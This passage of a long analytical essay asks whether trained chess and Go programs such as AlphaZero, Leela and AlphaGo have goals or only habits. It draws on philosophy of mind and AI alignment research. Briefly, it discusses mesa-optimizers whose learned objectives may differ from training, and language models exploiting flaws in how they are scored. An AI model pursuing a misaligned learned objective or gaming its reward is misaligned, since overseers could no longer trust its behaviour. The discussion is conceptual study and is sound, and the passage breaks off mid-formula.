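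By this definition, a chess network could have the unrepresented goal of winning queens. It is less clear that CHESS could have the goal of bringing its own queen out early. Chandler thought the program was designed to do this, but in the case Cummins described, it was a side effect that the programmer had tried to prevent. The case for a trained network is stronger. If training strengthened certain moves because they won queens and so led to wins, then winning queens is part of what those moves are for.

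### Fodor's requirement

Fodor treated Dennett's program as an apparent counterexample to his own theory in the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987; chapter reprinted in Bermúdez, *Philosophy of Psychology*, 2006). According to that theory, to believe something is to have a mental symbol with that meaning in one's "belief box", which means that the symbol plays the causal role of a belief. Thinking is a sequence of such symbols in which earlier ones cause later ones. If Dennett's program believes that its queen should come out early but contains no symbol with that meaning, the theory is false as it stands.

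Fodor considered replying that the program at least represents the more detailed rules that produce the habit, but rejected this because engineers can build a machine's rules into its wiring, and some rules have to be built in. A computer whose principles were only written down inside it would be like a blackboard with the principles on it: "When you turn the thing on, nothing happens."

Fodor therefore narrowed the requirement. If having a certain thought is a step in a mental process, the system must explicitly represent the content of that thought. His motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The rules that lead from one thought to the next may remain implicit. In Dennett's program, as Fodor understood it, the thought "better get the queen out early" never occurs, because consulting such a rule is not a step in the machine's operation, so the program doesn't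 need to represent it. But the program does compute over actual and possible board positions, so either it represents those positions explicitly or Fodor's theory is false of it.

By the same test, planets don't know Kepler's laws. Their movements comply with the laws, but no state that represents the laws makes them move. A program that regularly wins queens may likewise only be complying with "win the queen", without any state that represents that goal causing its moves.

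Chandler complained that Fodor had hedged his theory by tying talk of beliefs and desires to internal representations while allowing exceptions wherever the tie fails. The complaint has some force, since a defender can always reclassify an awkward example as a rule. But the claim that a program must represent the positions it considers is harder to evade. Programs that search satisfy it easily, because they construct every position they examine. A single-pass network receives only the current position and perhaps a few earlier ones. If it wins queens by considering positions several moves ahead, then by Fodor's principle it must contain states that stand for those positions. Otherwise, it chooses its moves in some other way.

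In his review of the book, Dennett raised a possibility that Fodor had left out. Someone might accept that there are internal states with both meanings and effects, but find them too unlike beliefs and desires to support the commonsense picture of the mind. Trained networks may well contain such states. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever the opponent's queen is undefended and makes the network more likely to capture it. The pattern would stand for something and influence the move, but it would be closer to noticing an opportunity than to wanting the queen.

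### Definitions from research on AI risk

Researchers who worry about what trained systems will pursue have proposed similar definitions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Training is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches for parameters that score well. It may produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. The network's objective might then differ from the one used in training, so a training process with good safety properties would not guarantee a safe network.

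Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a broader definition: a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether the behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that learns separate models of the current state of its surroundings, how actions change that state, and the reward in each state. To choose an action, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward, and uses these estimates to refine its plan. If the reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

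A single network without these separate parts can also qualify if it has learned representations that play the same role. Ngo and colleagues call these representations implicit, meaning that nobody set aside a component for the goal. They don't seem to mean what Cummins meant by inexplicit information, since the network must still have states that stand for outcomes, which his notion doesn't require. A network that only executed the rule "take the queen if it is undefended" would not be planning towards anything.

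Applied to the chess programs, the two definitions mostly agree:

| Program | Is it an optimizer? | Does it plan towards internally represented goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's design | Yes, its search compares piece totals | Yes, it favors positions with a better total |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes, its search uses the estimate *v* | Yes, it favors positions with a high *v* |
| Network in value play | Yes, over its legal moves | Yes, it favors moves with a high predicted chance of winning |
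| Network in policy play | Only if it searches within a single pass | Only if it predicts and compares outcomes within a single pass |

Winning the queen is not the objective in any of the first three rows.

AlphaZero is an optimizer because its engineers wrote a search for it. It is therefore not a mesa-optimizer, which would have to acquire its search through training. But training did shape the objective by determining which positions *v* rates highly.

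Policy play shows that the definition of an optimizer needs some care. If picking the most probable legal move counted as search, a network that labels photographs would also be an optimizer, since it picks the label with the highest score. In value play, the score estimates something beyond the choice itself, the chance of winning, and the result of the game can show that estimate to be wrong. The probabilities in AlphaZero's policy network only predict which moves its search would favor. It seems reasonable to count value play as optimization and leave policy play out unless the network turns out to search internally.

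The same network can then get different verdicts in value play and policy play, even if, like Monroe and Chalmers's largest, it plays almost equally well both ways. Someone who thinks that a goal must be represented should expect this, because the two procedures reach their moves differently, but someone who judges goals by behavior will find it absurd.

Ngo and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned human chess concepts such as king safety, as an example of a system that has learned robust representations of outcomes. This is weaker support than it appears, because the network may represent king safety to help it estimate who will win, and AlphaZero's search compares positions only by that estimate, *v*. Similarly, evidence that the network represents a threat to the queen would show that it has some of the concepts needed for a goal, but not that it treats the loss of the queen as an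 outcome to bring about.

Where a goal is located also affects what happens when the program improves. Ngo and colleagues point out that if a system's reward model is biased, better predictions can make its behavior worse, because it plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. Suppose Shannon's table of piece values had given a queen 20 points instead of 9. A deeper search would find more ways to trade two rooks for a queen. The program would score each trade as a gain of ten points, although by the usual values it loses one. A program that captured queens out of habit would have no such table to correct, and nobody could say in advance whether more computing time would make the habit better or worse.

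### What "explicit" means in a trained network

This view assumes that people can tell when a representation is explicit. They can in Shannon's program, because the queen's value, 9, is stored in a table. It is harder in a trained network, where thousands of numbers change with every position and any one of them may contribute to many judgements.

Dennett and Fodor agreed more about the meaning of "explicit" than about belief. As Chandler reports, Dennett's 1982 definition of explicit representation requires a physically structured object in the right place in the system, an interpretation for it, and a mechanism that reads it. Fodor likewise required a symbol with a structure of its own. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, objects that brains do not appear to store information in such neat units. He also argues that Fodor's motto rules out too much, because the connection strengths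 in a neural network influence every step of its processing without any explicit symbol.

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, offered a different standard. People tend to model explicitness on printed words, which have a definite location and meaning, keep that meaning when moved, and are immediately available to a reader. Kirsh gave priority to availability, writing in a passage that Steiner quotes that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". He required access in constant time, which means that it must not take longer as the material grows. A diagram of a chess position makes the queen's location explicit by this standard. A list of the moves played so far also determines the location, but a reader has to replay the game to find it, which takes longer with every move.

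The constant-time criterion is not much help with a chess network. A network with fifteen layers runs through all fifteen for every position, so everything it computes in a single pass takes the same fixed number of steps and would count as explicit. Researchers could instead ask how many layers the network needs before a piece of information is ready for use, which makes explicitness a matter of degree. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise of this kind, in which explicitness comes in degrees but still requires some structure.

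Information that a researcher can easily use may still be unavailable to the network. The positions of the pieces determine whether a player can capture the queen, so a powerful enough outside program could calculate this from the network's input even if the network never did.

Steiner argues that standards based on access blur the difference between information a system could use and information it is using now. Some of these standards also require that the system be able to use the information in many ways, which excludes states that serve a single process. A signal that a queen was trapped would fail this requirement if it affected only AlphaZero's value estimate, even though it would still change the program's play. Steiner proposes that a content is explicit when a distinct physical structure is active and has the function of carrying it. The structure may overlap with others, but not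 completely.

On this view, a chess network's tendency to win queens is implicit if it exists only in the parameters, which stay the same in every position and store many tendencies on top of one another. Patterns of activity change with the position. A pattern that occurs when a queen is about to be captured, and whose function is to signal this to later layers, could be explicit even if it is spread over hundreds of units.

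The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* depends on the word "explicitly", so it is open to the same dispute. Ngo and colleagues largely avoid the dispute by asking what role a state plays. Researchers can test this in a single-pass network without first agreeing on how tidy a representation must be. They can look for a state that seems to stand for the loss of the opponent's queen several moves ahead, then alter it. If the network switches to a different first move because the old one no longer seems to win the queen, the state was working as a prediction. If the network only becomes more or less likely to capture pieces, regardless of what the captures lead to, the state was probably part of a habit.

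## The view that trained players have habits of choice and no goals

A trained chess network may have only habits. On this view, training strengthened its tendency to make moves that tended to lead to wins, and the finished network makes such moves without aiming at the queen, checkmate or anything else. Winning is therefore not its goal, even though it plays as if it wanted to win.

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* defends a version of this view against MIRI's comparison between Stockfish and future AI.

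### What a chess program never does

The post's author finds it odd to describe the program as "trying to win", because after training it receives no reward for winning and no feedback for losing. It also has no information that the boards it receives come from the same game.

The author then lists things that a player determined to win might do but a chess program never does. If the opponent makes an illegal move, the program neither claims the game nor cheats in return. It doesn't try to frustrate human opponents, bait weak ones into mistakes or find more games to win. A larger network or longer training would not change this, because training never rewarded such behavior.

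The author accepts that the program optimizes winning, or something close to it, among legal chess moves. But many preferences would produce the same legal moves, and few of them amount to trying to win in the wider world. A player might want to win by any means, to win by legal moves only, or just to make the kind of move that training favored. Players with these preferences may differ only when they can do something other than make a legal move, such as distract the opponent.

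Finally, nothing in training selects those few. Every training example is a chess position, so preferences that agree on all chess positions receive the same corrections. The author adds that any neurons a network devoted to the world outside the board would waste computing power.

A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that chess programs are safe because they can do very little, not because they lack goals. Their only outputs are moves, so people could list all of them in advance and check that none is dangerous, which nobody could do for a more general system.

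The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. A language model has a vast number of possible outputs, but the author didn't expect that training one to play chess would make it want to win. The author also complained that *The Problem* uses the word "goal" about 80 times without defining it, and offered two definitions. A system is goal-oriented under the first definition if a simple description of what it is trying to achieve predicts its behavior. "Trying to win" predicts a chess program's behavior on the board but not in the real world, where the program ignores many actions that would help it win. A system is oriented toward a goal under the second definition if it moves toward the goal more than away from it. Chess programs easily meet this definition, but the author thought it too weak to predict how a system would behave in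 the long run.

### Which steps hold up

The lack of reward after training is very weak evidence that a trained player has no goals. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent aims at from the measures of its success. People learn many of their aims from feedback, and an agent whose training has ended can still act on what it learned. Someone who came to love chess by winning prizes may keep trying to win after the prizes stop. A program that searches also gets some feedback during play, because the rules supply the result when its search reaches checkmate. Programs differ in how much information they have for recognizing that the boards belong to one game. Ruoss and colleagues' network receives only the current position, so it can't see a draw by repetition coming, but AlphaZero and Leela also receive earlier positions.

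What the program never does is mostly weak evidence too. The MIRI employee was right that a program that can only output legal moves has no way to claim a game or annoy an opponent, so its failure to do so is not evidence of its preferences. Baiting weak opponents is different because it takes only legal moves. AlphaZero learned to estimate the results of games against itself, so its training gave it no reason to choose a risky line that only a weak player would fall for. A program trying to beat its current opponent might choose that line. "Win against a player like itself" may therefore describe AlphaZero's target better than "win", but this narrower target is still a target.

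The point about many preferences holds, but it only limits where the goal applies and doesn't show that there is no goal. A network that can only make chess moves has no behavior away from the board, so nothing determines what it would pursue there. On the board, Légal's mate distinguishes a preference for winning from a preference for queens, and self-play training penalizes taking the queen in such positions. The claim about training also holds for programs trained only on chess, but less well for language models, which learn about far more than chess.

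The games provide better evidence for the habit view. Ruoss and colleagues found that their networks sometimes fail to finish games they have practically won. In one game, their smallest network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that forced it in five. The training data gave every forced mate the same 100% chance of winning, so training did not favor quicker mates. The network also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another and eventually draw or even lose. To fix this, the researchers played Stockfish's choice whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

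Failing to finish the game counts against the goal of winning more than against goals in general. A player trying to win would finish the game, but a player whose goal is a high estimated chance of winning might not, because the moves it plays instead serve that goal equally well.

### Reward as the cause of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes how a network makes its choices, but that the trained network need not represent reward or care about it. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained a chess network in a way that shows how this can happen. They started with a strong Leela network and had it play against itself without search. For each move *a* in a position *s*, they calculated an advantage:

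$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s).$$

Here *v* is the estimated score for the player whose turn it is, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and *s′* is the position after the move, when it is the opponent's turn. Suppose the network rates a position at 0.5, then captures a queen and rates the opponent's prospects at 0.1. The advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase

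$$A(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gives to the move. A positive advantage makes the move more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The advantage only determines the direction and size of the adjustment to the network's weights. The network never receives it as an input, and the finished network chooses moves without it. If capturing undefended queens had a positive advantage thousands of times, the network would acquire a strong tendency to capture them. This process does not require the network to have an internal state that represents winning.

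This kind of training gives credit only to moves that the network tries. Miłosz and colleagues found that it mostly promoted winning moves that the network had already ranked second or third. Training recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 0.05. We should expect this if training adjusts existing habits, but the experiment lasted only 2,000 steps and the researchers kept the network close to its original behavior.

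A note added in 2023 limits Turner's essay to training in which reward directly adjusts the network's choices. AlphaZero's policy network instead learns to imitate the program's search, and Ruoss and colleagues' network learns to predict Stockfish's estimates. Imitation can also produce habits, but Turner's argument doesn't directly apply to it.

The argument also doesn't imply that trained networks have no goals. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it chose the reward over the pizza. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward anywhere. One that doesn't meet it may still pursue something that used to come with reward, which for a chess program might be winning or capturing pieces. Capturing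 the queen might then be a terminal goal, meaning one the network pursues for its own sake.

Some critics thought the essay's title failed to distinguish the training algorithm from the network it produces. The algorithm does look for parameters that earn more reward, even if the network doesn't aim at reward. Turner's claim is about the network, so the distinction clarifies the claim without refuting it.

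Others cited AlphaZero as a counterexample, arguing that a deep enough search replaces the network's estimates with the results of finished games, so the program as a whole aims at the result. Turner replied that a program that searches with a learned estimate may still aim at something that was only correlated with reward in training. The critics are right about unlimited search, but in most positions the program can't search anywhere near the end of the game, so its choice depends on the estimate.

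Another objection was that the essay covers only a narrow and largely outdated kind of training, and that today's language models do optimize reward because they exploit flaws in how they are scored. This behavior is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that had often gained reward by exploiting a flaw could keep doing so out of habit.

### How well networks play without search

Networks can play good chess without search. If they couldn't, the habit view would be hard to believe. Ruoss and colleagues' 2024 result was the first of this kind to attract wide attention. Their largest network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating against humans on Lichess. It learned from estimates that would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days to produce. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), from the same month, reports tests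 of Leela's own networks on puzzles without search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks are stronger than theirs when neither uses search.

The strongest network of this kind is now Leela's BT4, which has 191 million parameters. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared it with Ruoss and colleagues' networks:

| Network | How it chooses | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
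|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | Value play | 2044 | 86.2% | 14.2 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 136 million | Value play | 2257 | 92.7% | 215 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million | Value play | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| BT4, 191 million | Policy play | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| BT4, 191 million | Value play | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

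In policy play, BT4 outperforms the 270-million-parameter network with about one fifty-sixth of the computation. In value play, its rating is close to the 2470 that AlphaZero reached with 400 search simulations in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, though the two ratings come from different groups of opponents. Self-play training by Miłosz and colleagues raised BT4's policy-play rating by about 17 points, with a margin of error of about 8. They chose this trained version as the best of many, so the real gain is probably smaller.

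These ratings are weak evidence of how the networks would do against grandmasters in long games. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings run well above over-the-board ones and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. Still, a rating of 2374 against other programs is far too high for anyone to dismiss single-pass play as a few crude rules.

### Why strength does not reveal the method

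Networks this strong can't have memorized whole positions. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions that Ruoss and colleagues used for testing appeared in their training data, and nearly every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. But a network that handles new positions isn't necessarily planning. A rule such as "take an undefended queen unless that exposes your king" also applies to millions of new positions, and a network could store many far subtler rules.

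Ruoss and colleagues concluded that their network had learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based estimates. The evidence shows that its results come close to those of the search, but it could reach them without following the same steps. Similarly, a doctor may recognize measles at a glance and reach the same diagnosis that a laboratory test would give.

The alternative to a store of rules is what human players call calculation, which *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* describes as making moves solely in the mind and evaluating the resulting positions. Forced checkmates might reveal calculation, because the player has to prepare for replies several moves ahead. Miłosz and colleagues report that BT4 in policy play solves 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. If the last four moves of a mate in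 five are about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, BT4 finds the first move roughly 75% of the time.

That is impressive for a single pass, but either stored rules or internal calculation could produce it. Stored rules would probably cover long combinations less well, because such combinations are rarer and more varied. Calculation might become less reliable with each further move. Only a complete search to a fixed depth would be easy to recognize, because it would solve every mate within that depth and do much worse beyond it.

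The effect of adding layers doesn't settle whether a network looks ahead, either. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers and 81.3% with sixteen, then fell slightly with thirty-two. As the researchers point out, more layers would let a network work through a line move by move. The extra layers would also let it combine simple features of the present position into more complicated ones without considering future moves.

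A network's skill at puzzles can rise while its playing strength falls. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of BT4 on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating dropped by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original. This could happen if the network were a collection of separate habits, some of which improved while others got worse. It could also happen if the network calculates, and the training improved its calculation but damaged its judgement of quiet positions.

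To tell habits from goals, researchers need positions where a familiar pattern appears but the usual move fails because of something several moves later. They also need to alter the network's internal activity, as experiments on look-ahead in Leela's networks have done.

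## How search pursues a target that nothing in the program represents

AlphaZero with its search switched on is a good case for the first point of dispute, which is whether a program can pursue the queen as a means to winning when nothing inside it represents that target. Anyone can follow a written search by hand and list everything it uses, which is not possible for a single-pass network, where reading the parameters doesn't show whether the network plans.

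### How AlphaZero's search works

The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. Each branch is a legal move and leads to the position after it. ÚFAL's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), a set of university slides, lists the numbers that the program stores for each move *a* in a position *s*:

- *N*(*s*, *a*), how many times the search has tried the move
- *W*(*s*, *a*), the sum of the evaluations it got after trying the move
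- *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *W*/*N*, the average of those evaluations
- *P*(*s*, *a*), the probability that the policy network gives the move

*Q* is the usual symbol for the value of an action and has nothing to do with the queen.

The program then runs many simulations, each with three steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows one move after another through the tree until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated yet.
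2. **Evaluation.** The network looks at the new position once. Its move probabilities become the *P* values for the next moves, and its estimate *v* becomes the result of the simulation. If the game is over in that position, the program uses the actual result instead.
3. **Backup.** The program goes back along the path and updates *N* and *W* for every move on it. It reverses the sign of the result at each step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

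The selection rule comes from AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give it as

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left( Q(s_t,a) + c\,P(s_t,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s_t,b)}}{1+N(s_t,a)} \right).$$

Here *s_t* is the position the simulation has reached after *t* moves, and *a_t* is the move it tries next. The sum over all legal moves *b* counts every visit so far to the moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores, though in AlphaZero it grows slowly as the search goes on.

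Suppose *c* is 1.25 and the search has tried the moves in a position 100 times in total. It has tried move A 80 times with an average of 0.3, and move B 4 times with an average of 0.1. The policy network gave A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.2. A's total is 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.38 and B's is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the search tries B next. If B's average stays at 0.1 and no other move overtakes A or B, B's total falls below A's after five more tries, and the search returns to A.

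When the time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often, which can differ from the move it favored at first. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues followed one of AlphaZero's searches from a game against Stockfish through a million simulations. AlphaZero considered pushing one pawn and ended up pushing another.

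Nothing in this procedure mentions queens, captures or the value of a piece. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and when the game is over, and everything else depends on *P* and *v*.

### An invented position

The following example is invented and simpler than any real search. A program has three moves to choose from, and its opponent has two replies to each. The program sees only its probability of winning after each reply, and it assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program. If *w*(*a*, *r*) is the probability of winning after move *a* and reply *r*, the program plays

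$$\arg\max_a \min_r w(a,r).$$

The table shows three versions of the position.

| Version | Capture the queen | Quiet move | Give up own queen | The program plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 or 0.88 | 0.55 or 0.50 | 0.30 or 0.25 | The capture |
| One reply to the capture gives mate | 0.92 or 0.00 | 0.55 or 0.50 | 0.30 or 0.25 | The quiet move |
| Giving up its own queen wins by force | 0.92 or 0.88 | 0.55 or 0.50 | 1.00 or 1.00 | The queen sacrifice |

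The program takes the queen when, and only when, that is its best way to win. In the original version, the capture guarantees at least 0.88, compared with 0.50 for the quiet move and 0.25 for the sacrifice, so the program captures. In the second version, the opponent can answer the capture with checkmate, so the capture is worth 0.00 and the program doesn't make it. In the third, the program could still win the queen and reach a very good position, but it sacrifices its own queen instead because that guarantees a win.

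The program tries to capture the queen only while that is the best way to win, which is how an instrumental goal should behave. Yet it stores no value for the queen and has no state that means "capture the queen".

The search constructs the position without the queen and attaches 0.88 to the move, which someone who thinks that goals must be represented could count as representing the capture. But it treats the other two moves in the same way, and nothing in the search identifies the missing queen as the reason for the high number. A person trying to win the queen would look for moves that attack it and, if the opponent defended it, for another way to get it. The search tries moves without working backwards from the queen, and some of the lines that score well happen to win queens. On Cummins's account, the program has therefore not derived a subgoal, even though it makes the choices that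 such a subgoal would produce.

Unlike the program in the example, AlphaZero estimates the expected result on a scale from −1 to +1, which allows for draws. It also averages the evaluations after a move, as Silver and colleagues explain, instead of taking the worst reply. Averaging usually has a similar effect, because the selection rule also applies to the opponent's moves and soon concentrates on the strong ones. If 95 of 100 simulations after the capture go to the mating reply and 5 to the other, the average on the example's scale is 0.05 × 0.92, or about 0.05, so the program still avoids the capture.

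A program that counts a queen as 9 points and looks only one move ahead scores the capture at 9 and the other two moves at 0, because neither immediately wins or loses material. It therefore takes the queen in all three versions, including the one where this allows checkmate. It explicitly represents the queen's worth but doesn't pursue the queen as a means to winning. The program that uses only win probabilities does pursue the queen as a means to winning, without explicitly representing its worth.

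Real programs with hand-written scores avoided such a simple mistake. The 2016 Stockfish that Silver and colleagues describe applied its score only to "quiet" positions, after an extra search had resolved captures and checks. It also had rules that used the value of the pieces a move could capture to choose which moves to examine first. Such a rule can lead the program to examine a queen capture early without making it play the capture.

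Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage in several of its games against Stockfish. These sacrifices show that it doesn't always try to keep its material, but a program that represents the value of its pieces could also sacrifice them when it expected to gain more in return.

### Where the win probabilities come from

The invented example doesn't explain where 0.92 and 0.88 come from. In AlphaZero, the value network produces such numbers unless the search reaches the end of the game. The network may rate a position highly because one of its internal states represents the opponent's loss of the queen. In that case the program does contain something like the target, and the search only propagates the network's ratings. This possibility is serious because McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's value estimate depended mainly on material early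 in training.

A complete search would avoid the problem because it needs no estimates. It would follow every line to the end of the game, take the result from the rules and work backwards:

$$v^*(s) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_a \bigl(-v^*(s_a)\bigr) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here *z* is the result for the player whose turn it is, *s_a* is the position after move *a*, and the minus sign appears because the opponent moves next. A computer can do this for noughts and crosses. For chess, Silver and colleagues assume about 35 legal moves per position and games of about 80 moves, which gives roughly 10¹²³ sequences.

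A computer can evaluate a position with random playouts, in which it plays many games from that position to the end with random moves for both sides and counts how many it wins. A player with an extra queen should win more of these games, so a move that captures the opponent's queen gets a higher score. The program stores no value for the queen, whose worth affects the score only through the results of games played by the rules of chess.

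I think search with purely random playouts shows that such a program is possible. Such search can pursue the queen as a means to winning without representing that target, and it has no value network in which a representation could be hidden.

This doesn't establish whether AlphaZero represents its target, because programs of this simple kind play badly. Plain playouts reached only a weak amateur level in Go, and chess programs based on the traditional form of this search were much weaker than conventional engines. AlphaZero's strength comes from its network, and we can't learn what the network represents by following the search by hand.

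The search limits the harm that a bias toward queens could do, since it overrides the network's estimate wherever it reaches checkmate. Averaging also helps when the network rates some positions too high and others too low, because the errors tend to cancel. But if the network overrated every position in which the opponent had lost the queen, averaging would not cancel the errors. The program would then keep taking queens even when doing so harmed its position in ways its search did not reach.

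### What each part of AlphaGo contributes

The search also depends on the policy network, which could have learned to direct it to queen captures first. Silver and colleagues measured how much such a network matters in Go by removing parts of AlphaGo.

AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. The policy network learned from about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and got 57% of them right. The value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. AlphaGo also used playouts, in which a much faster program chose moves by matching small patterns of stones. That program predicted 24.2% of human moves correctly. The full version gave the value network and the playouts equal weight when evaluating a position.

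Each version in the table had five seconds per move on the same kind of machine, and the ratings are on the Elo scale.

| Parts in use | Rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1517 |
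| Playouts only | 1457 |

Removing the policy network lowered the program's rating by 813 points, more than removing either of the other parts. The policy network without any search also won 78% of its games against a version that searched using only playouts.

There is some dispute about what these ratings show. On one reading, AlphaGo plans but also relies on habit. Its search and evaluations work out the consequences of moves, while its policy network identifies the kind of move that people play in similar positions, and the combination is far stronger than planning alone. If AlphaZero plays chess in the same way, some of its queen captures may depend as much on habit as on planning.

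On the other reading, the policy network only saves time. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, and five seconds is too short to examine them all in depth. The policy network ranks every move in a single pass, while the value network would have to evaluate the position after each one. With enough time, the search should find the best move however the policy network ranks it, because the bonus in the selection rule shrinks with repeated visits and the average evaluation then mostly determines the choice.

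We can't choose between these readings from the ratings alone, because nobody gave the versions without the policy network extra time to make up for its absence. More computation did help the full program, whose rating rose from 2203 with one search thread to 2890 with forty. A much longer search could plausibly replace the policy network, but versions without it might not improve at the same rate. Those versions also still had moves suggested to them, by a simpler set of hand-designed patterns, so the table probably understates how much a search gains from suggestions of any kind.

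Silver and colleagues trained a second policy network through self-play, and it won more than 80% of its games against the one that imitated people. Yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the weaker network. They suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best move. AlphaGo's policy network was used to suggest moves worth examining, which takes a different skill from choosing the move to play.

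Suggestions can still decide the move when time is short. Take the version of the invented position in which giving up the queen wins by force, and suppose the policy network gives that sacrifice a probability of only 0.001. The capture's 0.88 chance of winning is 0.76 on the scale from −1 to +1, if there are no draws. A move that the search hasn't tried starts with *Q* = 0. With *c* = 1.25, the sacrifice's bonus after 800 simulations is

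$$1.25 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{800} \approx 0.035,$$

so the search has never looked at it, and the program takes the queen instead. If *c* stayed fixed, the first look would come after about 370,000 simulations. That is roughly six seconds at the 60,000 positions per second that Silver and colleagues report for AlphaZero in chess, and less if *c* grows. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore.

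Both readings therefore seem partly right. Given enough time, the program chooses between capturing and sacrificing by the estimated result. In a short search, a bias in which moves it examines can make it take a queen when a better move is available. An onlooker would see the same capture in both cases.

### Giving up points when ahead

AlphaGo's games can be used to test whether its search pursued winning or points. A player wins at Go by finishing with more points, so points are a natural intermediate target, much as queens are in chess. But a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin.

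Suppose one move leads to a win by 20 points with probability 0.90, and another to a win by half a point with probability 0.97. AlphaGo should choose the second. A program that maximized its average margin would choose the first, unless the losses that could follow that move were enormous.

AlphaGo's play fits that of a program that maximizes its chance of winning rather than its margin. After its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, Irpan (2016) noted that commentators had found some of its moves strange because they gave up points, and explained that such programs maximize their chance of victory. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" and not the size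 of the margin. The score alone is weak evidence, since a program maximizing its margin might also win narrowly against an opponent that good. The moves that gave up points are better evidence, because such a program would have played them only by mistake.

In the fifth game against Lee, AlphaGo made a larger sacrifice, letting a whole group of its stones die at moves 58 and 59. Fan, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, describes the sacrifice in his commentary *Game 5*. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed. Fan thought the choice foolish by human standards, but pointed out that the dead stones helped make AlphaGo's next move work, when it would have failed earlier. By move 68 the estimate was above 70%. Fan also thought that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to decide the game, so the steady estimate doesn't prove that letting the group die was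 good play. It does show that the program could lose a large group without rating its position much lower.

AlphaGo also gave up points when it was behind, with worse results. In the fourth game, which Lee won, it made threats that he could easily refute. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* cites moves 87 and 161 as threats that lost points or reduced AlphaGo's later chances. A player trying to keep the margin small would have avoided them. AlphaGo probably played them because, once nearly every move seems to lose, the estimated chances of winning are so close together that small errors can decide the choice. It was still choosing moves by their estimated chance of winning, even when those moves made an actual win less likely.

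## Which chess and Go concepts trained networks contain

Researchers have to examine AlphaZero's internal activity to find out whether its network represents a threatened queen. They usually use a probe, a small model they train to detect one concept in that activity.

### How a probe works

For every position, each of the twenty main layers of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board. Suppose researchers want to know whether the numbers at layer 10 contain the information that the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. They first write a short program that looks at a position and gives the right answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then they run the network on many positions, record the list of numbers **z** for each, and look for weights **w** and a constant *b* that bring

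$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b)}}$$

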